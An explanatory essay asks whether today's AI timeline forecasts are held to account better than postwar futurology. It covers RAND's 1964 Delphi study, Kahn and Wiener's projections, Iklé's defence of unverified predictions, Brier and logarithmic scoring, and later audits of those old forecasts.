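# Is AI forecasting more accountable than postwar futurology?

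## Postwar futurology and the question of how to check it

Futurology, also called futures studies, is the organised study of possible futures. It developed after 1945 in think tanks, universities and planning bodies, and by the late 1960s its practitioners had published forecasts of population, technology, war and daily life up to the year 2000 and beyond. They seldom checked how those forecasts turned out. Researchers, company leaders and forecasting groups now publish dates by which they expect artificial intelligence to match people at various kinds of work. Judging whether these newer forecasts are held to account better than the old ones requires some knowledge of what the postwar futurists did, who funded them, and why some of them thought checking mattered less than one might suppose.

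### The institutions and their clients

Many of the methods came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California. *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America* (Dayé, 2020) traces RAND to a collaboration between the US Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company shortly after the Second World War. The atomic bomb had made much military experience look useless, and governments without precedents turned to civilian experts. RAND's researchers went further and treated experts as a source of knowledge about the future. Members of the Mathematics Division developed the Delphi method, in which a researcher polls experts anonymously over several rounds and shows them the group's answers between rounds. Members of the Social Science Division had experts play governments in simulated crises.

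Herman Kahn, a strategist who had worked at RAND, founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 with Max Singer and Oscar Ruebhausen. According to the Hudson Institute's *History & Values*, its staff turned to domestic, social and economic questions as money for military research shrank. Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's inventors, left RAND and co-founded the Institute for the Future in 1968. The new institute's early reports include a four-volume study of employee benefits for the chemical company DuPont, one volume of which was a Delphi survey, and a study of long-range forecasting methods for Connecticut.

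The most academic of these ventures was the Commission on the Year 2000, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up with money from the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation. Its first papers appeared in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of the Academy's journal, *Daedalus*. The chairman, the sociologist Daniel Bell, was appalled that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations had "discovered" poverty and air pollution as if they were new, and he wanted a body that would anticipate such problems. He did not promise predictions. He wrote that no reliable methods of forecasting existed, even for technology, and that the serious work was to define alternatives from which a society could choose.

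It was sensibly modest of futurologists to lay out several alternatives, but it made them harder to hold to account because they had not said which one would happen. Their clients had little reason to press them for an answer. An air force, a chemical company or a state planning body wanted help with a current decision, which it would make long before anyone could check the forecast.

### The 1964 Delphi study

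In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) tried to forecast up to fifty years ahead. Other futurists treated this Delphi study as a basic document. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people and received answers from 82, of whom 35 worked at RAND and seven more were RAND consultants. They ran six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention, and future weapons, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart.

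The science panel shows how the rounds worked. Its members began by listing inventions and discoveries that they thought both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items and then asked how probable it was that each would arrive in each of several periods. They used the answers to work out the year by which each respondent gave an item an even chance of having happened. They then took the median of those years and the quartiles, which bracket the middle half of the panel. In the third questionnaire they reported where the panel agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. They also chose 17 of the disputed items, reworded some of them and asked about them again. The last questionnaire presented the majority view and the minority's reasons and asked everyone to reconsider.

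The procedure was meant to provide the benefit of a group without the drawbacks of a meeting, where, according to the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, compromise, strong personalities and deference to senior people can spoil the result. The answers converged on the questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, with the gap between the quartiles typically shrinking to about five-eighths of its original width.

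It is easy to read more into that figure than it can bear. It measures agreement, and a panel can agree on a wrong date as readily as on a right one. Gordon and Helmer themselves conceded that the feedback exerted a mild, anonymous social pressure. Changes of wording muddied things further. The automation panel had to say when there would be a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. Before the final round the researchers added that "comprehends" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median then moved from 1995 to 1990 and the upper quartile from 2025 to 2000. Some of the panel may have learned something about machines in the interval, but some may simply have found out what the question was. (The added note also made the forecast far easier to check, which was not its purpose.)

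Gordon and Helmer turned the results into short portraits of the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100. In 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon, automated libraries, and personality-control drugs in wide and accepted use. By 2000 men would have landed on Mars, and automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The portraits of 1984 and 2000 use the plain future tense, which leaves out most of the uncertainty recorded in the questionnaires. Their dates are medians of the years by which panelists gave each event an even chance of happening, so even a panel with flawless judgement would have expected about half of the events not to have happened by their median dates.

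The researchers acknowledged that many questions were ambiguous, panel members came and went, and some experts answered outside their field. They wrote that "no claims are made, or can be made" for the reliability of the predictions. They argued that publishing was still worthwhile because planners rely on intuitions about the distant future anyway, and it is better to collect experts' intuitions in an orderly way than to leave them unspoken. They closed with seven lines of further research, including better ways of choosing experts, weighting their answers and designing the feedback, but none involved checking the predictions once their dates had arrived.

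### Kahn and Wiener's "surprise-free" projection

A scenario is a connected story of how events might unfold, with or without a probability attached. Kahn was the best-known scenario writer, and Time's *The Futurists* introduced general readers to his "scenario writing" alongside Delphi and computer models. For the Commission, he and his colleague Anthony Wiener described a fuller procedure, which they published in Daedalus.

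Kahn and Wiener began with thirteen long-term trends that they expected to last at least another 33 years, including urbanisation, rising literacy, an increasingly secular culture and a growing capability for mass destruction. They grouped the century's events into 33-year blocks to see what had changed from one to the next, then projected quantities such as population and national product. The result was a "surprise-free" projection, meaning one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility. It drew on past trends and on the theory and evidence that shaped expectations at the time, so their figure for world population in 2000 was 6.4 billion, while a naive projection gave 7.2 billion.

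Kahn and Wiener developed this projection into a "Standard World" and added eight "canonical variations". Nations are more integrated in two of these, more inward-looking in three, and in greater disarray in three, though even the disorderly worlds contain no large central war. Kahn and Wiener gave none of them a numerical probability. They wrote that the curve of probabilities often looks flat so far ahead, and that a forecaster who wants to explore any prediction must to some extent make it up.

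It is hard to say what would have counted against this projection. It deliberately left out invasion, revolution, depression and much else, and its authors added that 33 years without many surprises would itself be very surprising. A future that departed from the Standard World would therefore either resemble one of the variations or be one of the surprises they had told readers to expect. They did try the idea on the past. They listed the main events of 1900 to 1933 and of 1933 to 1966, from the First World War to decolonisation, and judged that probably nobody speculating in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of them. By their own account, then, a surprise-free projection would have missed much of what mattered in both periods.

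Parts of the work are specific enough to check, including the population figure and a list of one hundred technical innovations that it said would "almost certainly" occur by the end of the century. The items on the list vary in how specific they are. A small battery-operated television for less than $20 can be checked against what shops sell, but "new techniques in adult education" is so broad that it was almost bound to come true.

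Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations includes the transmission of facsimiles to homes and businesses, possibly with news, and RAND's automation panel had also forecast newspapers printed in the home. Bell, introducing the same issue of the journal, complained that people forget the predicted gadgets that never arrive, and gave the example of a newspaper that would come out of the television set by facsimile. The idea may have been good but early. Still, where nobody keeps a record, a forecaster can repeat a failed prediction with a new date without answering for the earlier miss.

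### Iklé's defence of the unverified prediction

The most careful discussion of how to judge such work came from inside the Commission, in an essay for *Daedalus* by the social scientist Fred Charles Iklé, *Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?* He began with the worry that, without some way to distinguish good predictions from bad, efforts to anticipate the future must remain "essentially dilettante", and forecasters cannot tell whether they are improving.

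Iklé thought that a judge must ask what a prediction about society is for before scoring it. A physical scientist need only ask whether a prediction came true, but anyone can produce a long run of true predictions about society that are trivial, useless or even harmful.

Some predictions help people choose the future they prefer by setting out what would follow from different courses of action. Others only get a person to act, by inventing a difference between options that look equally good, much as a soothsayer might. Tossing a coin would work as well. Iklé named these predictions after Buridan's ass, the donkey of medieval philosophy that starves between two equal heaps of hay because it has no reason to choose one over the other. They often seem to come true because people tend to talk up whatever they have chosen.

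In a guessing game, such as a bet on the World Series, who is right matters far more than the subject, so the game cannot end until somebody verifies the answer. A futuristic novel only has to be plausible. People also want predictions for their spiritual edification, out of curiosity about where history is heading. Iklé called these Sunday predictions, to distinguish them from the working predictions of Monday to Saturday. He suspected that much of the writing about the future was of the Sunday kind, intriguing to read but with no effect on what anyone would do.

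Having separated these purposes, he argues that predictions meant to guide choices should not have to be verified. Such a prediction has served its purpose once it has helped someone choose well, and nothing that happens afterwards can add to that. Verification is also often impossible. If a soothsayer tells an investor to buy Chrysler shares instead of Ford, the investor can later compare the two prices. But if the advice is to buy a Chrysler car instead of a Ford, the buyer will never know how the Ford would have run. Most public policy decisions are like the choice of car, because no one can observe how the rejected option would have turned out.

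Iklé therefore defined the quality of predictions by their results. One set is better than another if acting on it leads to a future people like more than the one they would have had by acting on the other. He saw at once that this comparison is possible only in hindsight, after the choice has been made, and that even then only one of the two futures has happened. It also depends on what people will like by then, which may differ from what they like now.

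Iklé (1971), in *Social Forecasting and the Problem of Changing Values*, made the idea more practical. For example, a city authority planning new housing could draw a table whose columns are possible sizes of the future population, low and high, and whose rows are building programmes. Each cell holds the overcrowding, or the number of empty homes, that would result. A forecast is useful for planning if it fits somewhere in a table like this, unlike a description of life in the year 2000 that is not tied to any planning decision.

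The table helps to show why the defence deserves respect. Suppose the authority will choose the large programme whenever high growth looks more likely than not. One forecaster puts the chance of high growth at 60 per cent and another at 90. The authority would choose the large programme on either forecast, so the difference in their accuracy does not matter for this decision. A forecaster who noticed that the city had left a cheaper programme out of the table might do more good than either.

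But the defence applies to only part of the table. Nobody can observe the cells in the rows the city didn't choose, which give the housing shortage under programmes it never built. But anyone can check the columns by comparing the actual population with the forecast, whichever programme the city chose (unless the building itself drew people in). Over many such decisions, with different thresholds, a forecaster who says 90 when 60 is right will sooner or later lead somebody to the wrong choice. So being unable to judge the whole decision is no reason not to check the forecast behind it.

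Iklé did not really deny this. For guiding predictions, he wrote, accuracy is "no longer irrelevant, even though it may be difficult to judge". He compared a forecast with the outcome himself when he wanted to show that panels can sometimes foresee a major war. In a poll taken around New York in April 1937, 62 per cent of respondents expected another great European war to begin between 1939 and 1945, and he called the accuracy astonishing. He was much harder on RAND's 1964 panel, whose median estimates, as Gordon and Helmer summarised them, gave a 10 per cent chance of another major war within ten years and 25 per cent within 25. Iklé complained that nobody, including the panel's own members, seemed prepared to act on these probabilities. People who took them seriously, he remarked, would have rearranged their lives or lobbied for a different defence policy.

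A decade later Helmer (1977), Delphi's co-inventor, made a similar argument in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*. He admitted to "slight disenchantment" with the field, which he attributed largely to inaccurate predictions. He replied that planners need forecasts anyway, and that even a small average improvement in their plans would justify the effort. That may well be right, but nobody can establish an average improvement without looking at a good number of outcomes. If forecasts are judged only on usefulness, by a futurist and a satisfied client on the day of delivery, it is hard to see how any forecast could fail.

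### Four tests of accountability

A reasonable standard for forecasters, then, requires more than a client's thanks but less than proof that the advice was good. It consists of four questions, which apply equally to a Delphi panel and the head of an AI company. Does the forecast have a date and wording clear enough for a stranger to tell whether it came true? Does it include a probability, so that readers can distinguish a confident error from a hesitant one? Does someone later check it against the forecaster's full record, including the misses? Does the forecaster lose anything by being wrong, whether money, reputation or the next commission?

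RAND's 1964 study does fairly well on the first two. Many of its items have dates, some have usable definitions, and the medians mark the dates by which events were given an even chance of happening. Its record on the third is thin. Helmer could cite one early comparison of Delphi forecasts with events, made at his own institute, and he called the result favourable. RAND's later retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), picks out some hits, such as artificial organs, and some misses, such as the control of gravity, but a selection like that cannot give a success rate. As for consequences for being wrong, Gordon and Helmer published the medians and quartiles of each panel and tabulated their respondents by profession, so no individual expert had a record to defend.

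Kahn and Wiener at least put their names to their projection, but they gave no probabilities that readers could hold them to, and it is not obvious that mistakes would have hurt them. The Hudson Institute still presents *The Year 2000*, the book that grew out of their work for the Commission, as an example of thinking about the future in unconventional ways. That description would fit the book whether or not its projections had come true.

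## How a forecast can be scored

The futurists of the 1960s already had a way to check probabilities against events. In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, published a scoring rule that forecasting researchers still use more than any other. Meteorologists had argued for half a century about how to score weather forecasts, partly because any scoring system gives forecasters a goal other than predicting the weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) described colleagues "playing the system", who often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than whether it would rain. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to state anything except what they believed.

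### The Brier score and the case for honesty

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who gives rain a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecaster who says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, and one who is certain and wrong scores 1. The overall score is the average across questions.

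(Brier himself added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", which doubles every figure. The four-year geopolitical tournament that Merkle and Hartman (2018) analyse in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* used the doubled scale too, so it pays to check before comparing Brier scores from different places.)

To see why honesty pays, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. As she sees it, there is a chance p that the event happens and costs her (1 − q)², and a chance 1 − p that it doesn't and costs her q². Her expected score is

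p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pq + q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. So the honest report has the lowest expected score, and any other report raises the expected score by the square of its distance from what she believes.

If a forecaster believes an event has a 30 per cent chance of happening, reporting 30 per cent gives her an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Rounding down to zero because the event probably won't happen raises the expected score to 0.30, and hedging at 50 per cent raises it to 0.25.

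A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if doing so always worsens it. John McCarthy, who designed the programming language Lisp, was the first to state the idea clearly, in 1956, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the distance between the probability and the outcome, a forecaster who thought an event had a 30 per cent chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30 per cent and 0.30 for reporting zero. She would therefore do best to round every forecast to 0 or 100 per cent.

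Even specialists can make mistakes about scoring rules. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026) proposed a more readable score for ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public leaderboard of AI forecasting systems. The score is one minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. A Brier score of 0.086 becomes 70.6 per cent, which is what someone would get by always giving 70.6 per cent to events that happen and 29.4 per cent to events that don't. They wrote that the new index was strictly proper because it ranked forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader pointed out that for a single question the index depends only on the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration, and Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew the claim in March 2026. The practical harm is probably slight,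 because the gain from exaggerating shrinks as the number of questions grows.

### The logarithmic score and confident errors

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper. The expected score is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), and setting its slope to zero gives q = p again. The two rules differ most in how they score forecasters who were nearly certain and wrong.

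| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

When a forecast turns out wrong, having given it 99.9 per cent rather than 90 adds less than a quarter to the Brier penalty but triples the logarithmic one. A single wrong forecast made with complete certainty makes the average logarithmic score infinite, and no later forecasts can repair it. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared forecasts of solar flares from four organisations. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a slightly better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its average logarithmic score was infinite because it had given zero probability to something that then occurred. The economist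 Reinhard Selten objected to the logarithmic rule because he thought it unacceptable to treat such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin".

The better rule depends on what the forecast is for. Suppose the true chance of a disaster this year is one in a thousand. Compared with giving that chance, calling the disaster impossible worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score by only a millionth of a point, exactly as much as saying two in a thousand. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that this symmetry may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous than it is with earthquakes. Both rules are in regular use. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the two large public forecasting sites differ, with Good Judgment Open scoring its users by the Brier rule and Metaculus by the logarithmic one.

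### Why calibration is not enough

A single number does not reveal what a forecaster is good or bad at. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* sets out the calculation. The analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability, putting all the 10 per cent forecasts together, for example, and finds how often the event happened in each group. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and that frequency. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it measures how well the forecaster separated more likely cases from less likely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals b(1 − b), where b is the fraction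 of occasions on which the event happens.

Three hypothetical forecasters each give a daily chance of rain for the same hundred days, thirty of which turn out wet. The first always says 30 per cent. The second says 10 per cent on sixty days, six of which are wet, and 60 per cent on the other forty, twenty-four of which are wet. The third is overconfident, saying 0 per cent on the same sixty days and 90 per cent on the other forty.

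| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10% or 60% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0% or 90% | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.192 |

The forecaster who always says 30 per cent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a particular day. The overconfident forecaster is poorly calibrated but still gets a better score. His forecasts are also easier to correct, because anyone who knows his habits can read his "90" as 60. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert write that a statistician can correct calibration afterwards but cannot add resolution. Brier had found similar overconfidence in a series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80 per cent or more, it rained about half the time, and he suggested that they adjust their scale.

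Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give a neater example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. One of a hundred cardinals will be elected pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1 per cent chance has perfect calibration. Another gives 10 per cent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5 per cent to each of the rest. Her calibration looks bad, because one in five of her 10 per cent forecasts came true, yet she plainly knew more. The Brier score, where lower is better, puts her ahead, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099. A claim that a forecaster is "well calibrated" therefore doesn't show how much the forecaster knew.

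The split also becomes less meaningful when the questions have little in common. "How often did it rain?" has a natural answer, but the proportion of "yes" outcomes across questions about elections, epidemics and share prices depends on their wording. "Will the minister resign?" and "Will the minister stay?" are the same question with opposite answers. Merkle and Hartman point out that relabelling answers this way changes the calibration and resolution figures, and they suggest averaging over the possible labellings.

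### Baselines and shared questions

Both conclave scores are far better than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50 per cent, even though one of the forecasters knew only the number of cardinals. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, warns that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without skill. A score should therefore be compared with a baseline, which is the score that a simple rule would have earned on the same questions. This comparison is commonly summarised as a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline.

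Brier's original paper compared a forecaster with a constant forecast. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the doubled scale for ten forecasts of rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 30 per cent would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster's skill score is about 55 per cent. Brier noted that nobody would have known the 30 per cent in advance. A constant forecast based on a long-run average of 20 per cent would have scored 0.44.

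The choice of baseline can make a forecaster look much better, especially when the quantity being forecast has a trend. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures between 1983 and 2009, a period of warming. The forecasts had an average error of 0.138 degrees. They were 37 per cent better than a baseline built from the whole period's temperatures, which had an error of 0.22 degrees, but only 23 per cent better than a rule that started from the previous summer's temperature, which had an error of 0.18 degrees. AI benchmark scores have risen much faster than European summers have warmed, so beating a forecast of "no change" on a benchmark shows very little, and a forecast that the trend will continue is a fairer baseline.

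Scores from different sets of questions are even harder to compare. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with fifty coin-flip questions and fifty about events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is modestly informed about the coin flips averages about 0.10. The ranking depends a good deal on the mix of questions. When people choose their own questions, their average scores reflect what they chose as well as how much they know, as *An IRT forecasting model* points out.

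The simplest remedy is to make everyone answer the same questions. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) require this of AI systems within each round of their leaderboard, and fill in any missing forecasts. For questions taken from a prediction market or forecasting site, they use the crowd's forecast. This is a sensible precaution against systems that copy the crowd, but it also lets a system match the crowd on those questions by submitting nothing. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose measuring how far a system improves on the crowd.

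Comparing scores across rounds also requires a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects that the comparison between superforecasters and newer AI systems depends on this adjustment, because the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024 and the newer systems answer different ones. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services.

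### Scoring a forecast of a date

Many AI forecasts are about when something will happen, and a careful forecaster will spread probability over many years. The continuous ranked probability score can be used to grade such a forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the Brier score for a yes-or-no threshold, added up over every possible threshold. For dates, each threshold is a year, and the yes-or-no question is whether the event will have happened by the end of that year.

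Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, 30 per cent by the end of 2028, then 50, 70 and 90 per cent for the next three years, and 100 per cent by the end of 2032. The event happens in 2030. It had not happened by the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029, so the squared errors for those years are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25. For 2030, 2031 and 2032, when it had happened, the squared errors are 0.09, 0.01 and 0, which brings the total to 0.45.

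The score is measured in years. If the event happens in 2030, someone who announces "2028" is wrong about two thresholds, the ends of 2028 and 2029, and scores 2, the number of years by which the date was off. This lets a reader compare a single date with a full distribution on one scale. The score also penalizes vagueness, since a forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over the twenty years from 2027 to 2046 scores about 3.8, which is worse than the confident forecast of 2028.

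The method is still of some use when a forecast gives only a median and two quartiles, as those from RAND's panels did in 1964. These fix three points on the curve, and an analyst can roughly estimate the rest. The method also needs an outcome, so until the event happens, they can score only the thresholds already past.

### Contests, correlated questions and convenient questions

The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that forecasters want the best expected score, but many of them want to win. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two people who compete for one prize, one believing that an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening and the other 90. If both report honestly, the one who says 80 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20 per cent chance. If she says 95 instead, her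 average score will be worse, but she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her chance of the prize to 80 per cent.

Some contestants do this. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on college basketball, said in an interview that he had modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games, and then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest who also set out to maximise his chance of winning. Sempere and Lawsen, in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, criticised Metaculus tournaments on similar grounds, and added that prizes for the top few places discourage people from sharing what they know. A public reputation may create much the same incentive, since a commentator remembered for one bold call has little reason to say 60 per cent.

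Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that chooses its winner without using chance can always make honesty the uniquely best strategy. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest report must sometimes do just as well. They propose holding a lottery for each event, with better odds for better scores, and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, the most accurate forecaster almost always wins. But this method guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only if learning about one event would not change a forecaster's mind about the others.

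That condition often fails. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about American policy in 2025. Most of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. Someone who treats one candidate's victory as certain has roughly an even chance of scoring very well on all of those questions. If many people enter, the top scorer will probably be someone who made such a bet and got lucky. Questions about whether AI systems will pass ten different benchmarks by December have the same weakness, because all ten depend on the pace of progress that year.

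A standard statistical formula shows roughly how much this matters. If the scores on n questions have an average correlation of r, their mean is as noisy as the mean of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent scores. With a hundred questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five, so a record of a hundred forecasts may provide little more evidence than a record of five independent ones. Each system on ForecastBench makes about 11,250 forecasts in a round, according to slides by the ForecastBench Team (2025), but these come from 500 basic questions. The total is higher because the benchmark asks about the same data series at eight dates and also pairs questions up.

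A further problem is that question writers need answers that nobody will dispute and that will arrive reasonably soon, which makes prices, sports results and published statistics attractive. About half of the questions in ForecastBench's original bank came from a single database of armed conflicts, although its designers then drew equally from each source to limit the effect. Good Judgment adds that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons. A question about a benchmark score next spring is much easier to write than one about whether AI can do most intellectual work, and skill at the first may not carry over to the second.

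Even convenient questions sometimes resolve wrongly. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1 to 5 per cent for one automated method of resolution. If 2 per cent of resolutions are wrong, an event that is certain to happen resolves "yes" only 98 per cent of the time. A forecaster who wants a good score should therefore say 98 per cent rather than 100, to allow for errors in resolution as well as uncertainty about the event.

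### Scoring and grading

Most people who look back at a prediction simply grade it as a hit, a miss or something in between, which ignores how confident the forecaster was. Suppose two people make the same ten calls and eight come true. One said 80 per cent each time and the other said 99. Both have a hit rate of 80 per cent, but their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.196, because the second person was far too sure. Kučinskas and colleagues give the extreme case of a forecaster who says 51 per cent for everything that happens and 49 per cent for everything that doesn't. She is always on the right side of 50 per cent, but her Brier score is 0.24, barely better than if she had said 50 per cent every time.

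The hit rate is proper but not strictly proper. As Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, it depends only on which side of 50 per cent a forecast falls, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 60 per cent can expect the same score whether they report 60 or 99. Like any other score, a hit rate also needs a baseline. The WWRP/WGNE group gives the example of an invented year of yes-or-no rain forecasts, 83 per cent of which were correct. Since 260 of the 365 days were dry, a forecaster who said "no rain" every morning would have been right 71 per cent of the time.

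Grading is still used because scoring requires a stated probability, and most public predictions do not include one. Kahn and Wiener wrote that their hundred innovations would "almost certainly" arrive by the end of the century, which might mean 90 per cent or 99. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for each miss would be twice as large at 99 per cent as at 90. Later researchers could count the hits on the list, but to score it they would have had to invent the probabilities.

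## What audits of postwar forecasts found decades later

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had a panel of technologists and futurists judge all one hundred innovations Kahn and Wiener had predicted. The panel rated fewer than half of them as good and timely forecasts.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright's ratings worked. Muehlhauser was studying old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far it could rely on new ones. Eight judges independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 a prediction that had not come true yet but still might, a 4 a wrong prediction, and a 5 one that made the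 judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent met that standard.

The average combines whether an innovation arrived with how impressive it was to foresee it. If five judges gave a forecast a 2 and three gave it a 3, it would average 2.375 and fail, although most judges thought it had come true. If four judges gave it a 1 and four gave it a 3, it would average 2 and pass. Muehlhauser notes that averaging such ratings is technically improper but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result.

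Accuracy also varied widely by subject. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, while no other field exceeded 50 per cent. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation, and a third was about using nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining.

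Whether 45 per cent is a bad result depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. In the book version of their work, they called the innovations "very likely". They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion arguing that each had a "great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser considers two readings. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive, or they may have meant that 90 to 95 of them each had a great likelihood of arriving, which could be as low as 65 per cent.

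He prefers the first reading because the book next lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between one to five and five to one mean probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If the hundred innovations were all likelier than these 25, Kahn and Wiener must have put each of them above 83 per cent.

That is a lot to hang on a loose phrase, but the Brier score shows that the verdict hardly depends on it. Suppose they gave every innovation a 90 per cent chance and 45 arrived. Each hit costs 0.01 and each miss 0.81, so their average score is

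(45 × 0.01 + 55 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.45

Always saying 50 per cent would have earned a better score, 0.25. Other readings of "very likely" give other scores.

| Probability given to every innovation | Brier score if 45 of 100 arrive |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.45 |
| 83% | 0.39 |
| 65% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

Any single probability above 50 per cent would score worse than 0.25, and hardly anybody uses "very likely" to mean less than 50 per cent. Kahn and Wiener were far too sure about almost everything except computers and communication, where they were only a little too sure. Four in five of those forecasts were right, so the same 90 per cent would have scored about 0.17.

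Muehlhauser raises several objections to judging them this way. Many of the forecasts are ambiguous, and the judges differed greatly in how many they thought had come true. They agreed least about items such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same hundred innovations, so we can't know whether well-informed contemporaries would have done better. The only available baseline is always saying 50 per cent, which is very undemanding. Kahn and Wiener also denied in their introduction that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. This last objection is the weakest, because they made predictions when they called a hundred innovations very likely and quoted betting odds on 25 more.

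### RAND's 1964 study and fifteen other documents

In RAND's review of its 1964 study, Bauman counts automatic translation and oral contraceptives among the successes, but points out that the panel underestimated population growth. It forecast a world population of 8 billion in 2100, and the population had already reached 7.8 billion by 2020, about eighty years earlier.

Open Philanthropy paid Bryce Space and Technology, a consulting firm, to check old long-range forecasts systematically, and *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) describes the work. Open Philanthropy picked 17 documents, including Kahn and Wiener's book, reports by NASA and the United Nations, *The Limits to Growth* and the RAND study. One contained only other people's forecasts. The other 16 yielded 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and the analysts judged 761 of them clear enough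 to assess. They searched for evidence of whether and when each event had happened, using two independent sources where possible, and settled 435 cases.

A forecast succeeded if the event happened close enough to the predicted date. The analysts allowed an error of 30 per cent of the forecast's length in either direction, so an event that someone in 1964 had forecast for 1984 had to happen between 1978 and 1990. If the forecast gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it. By this standard 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35 per cent. Kahn and Wiener got 12 right out of 32, and RAND's 1964 study 11 out of 61, which is 18 per cent. (Mullins's table prints 16.4 per cent for RAND, which would be ten successes.)

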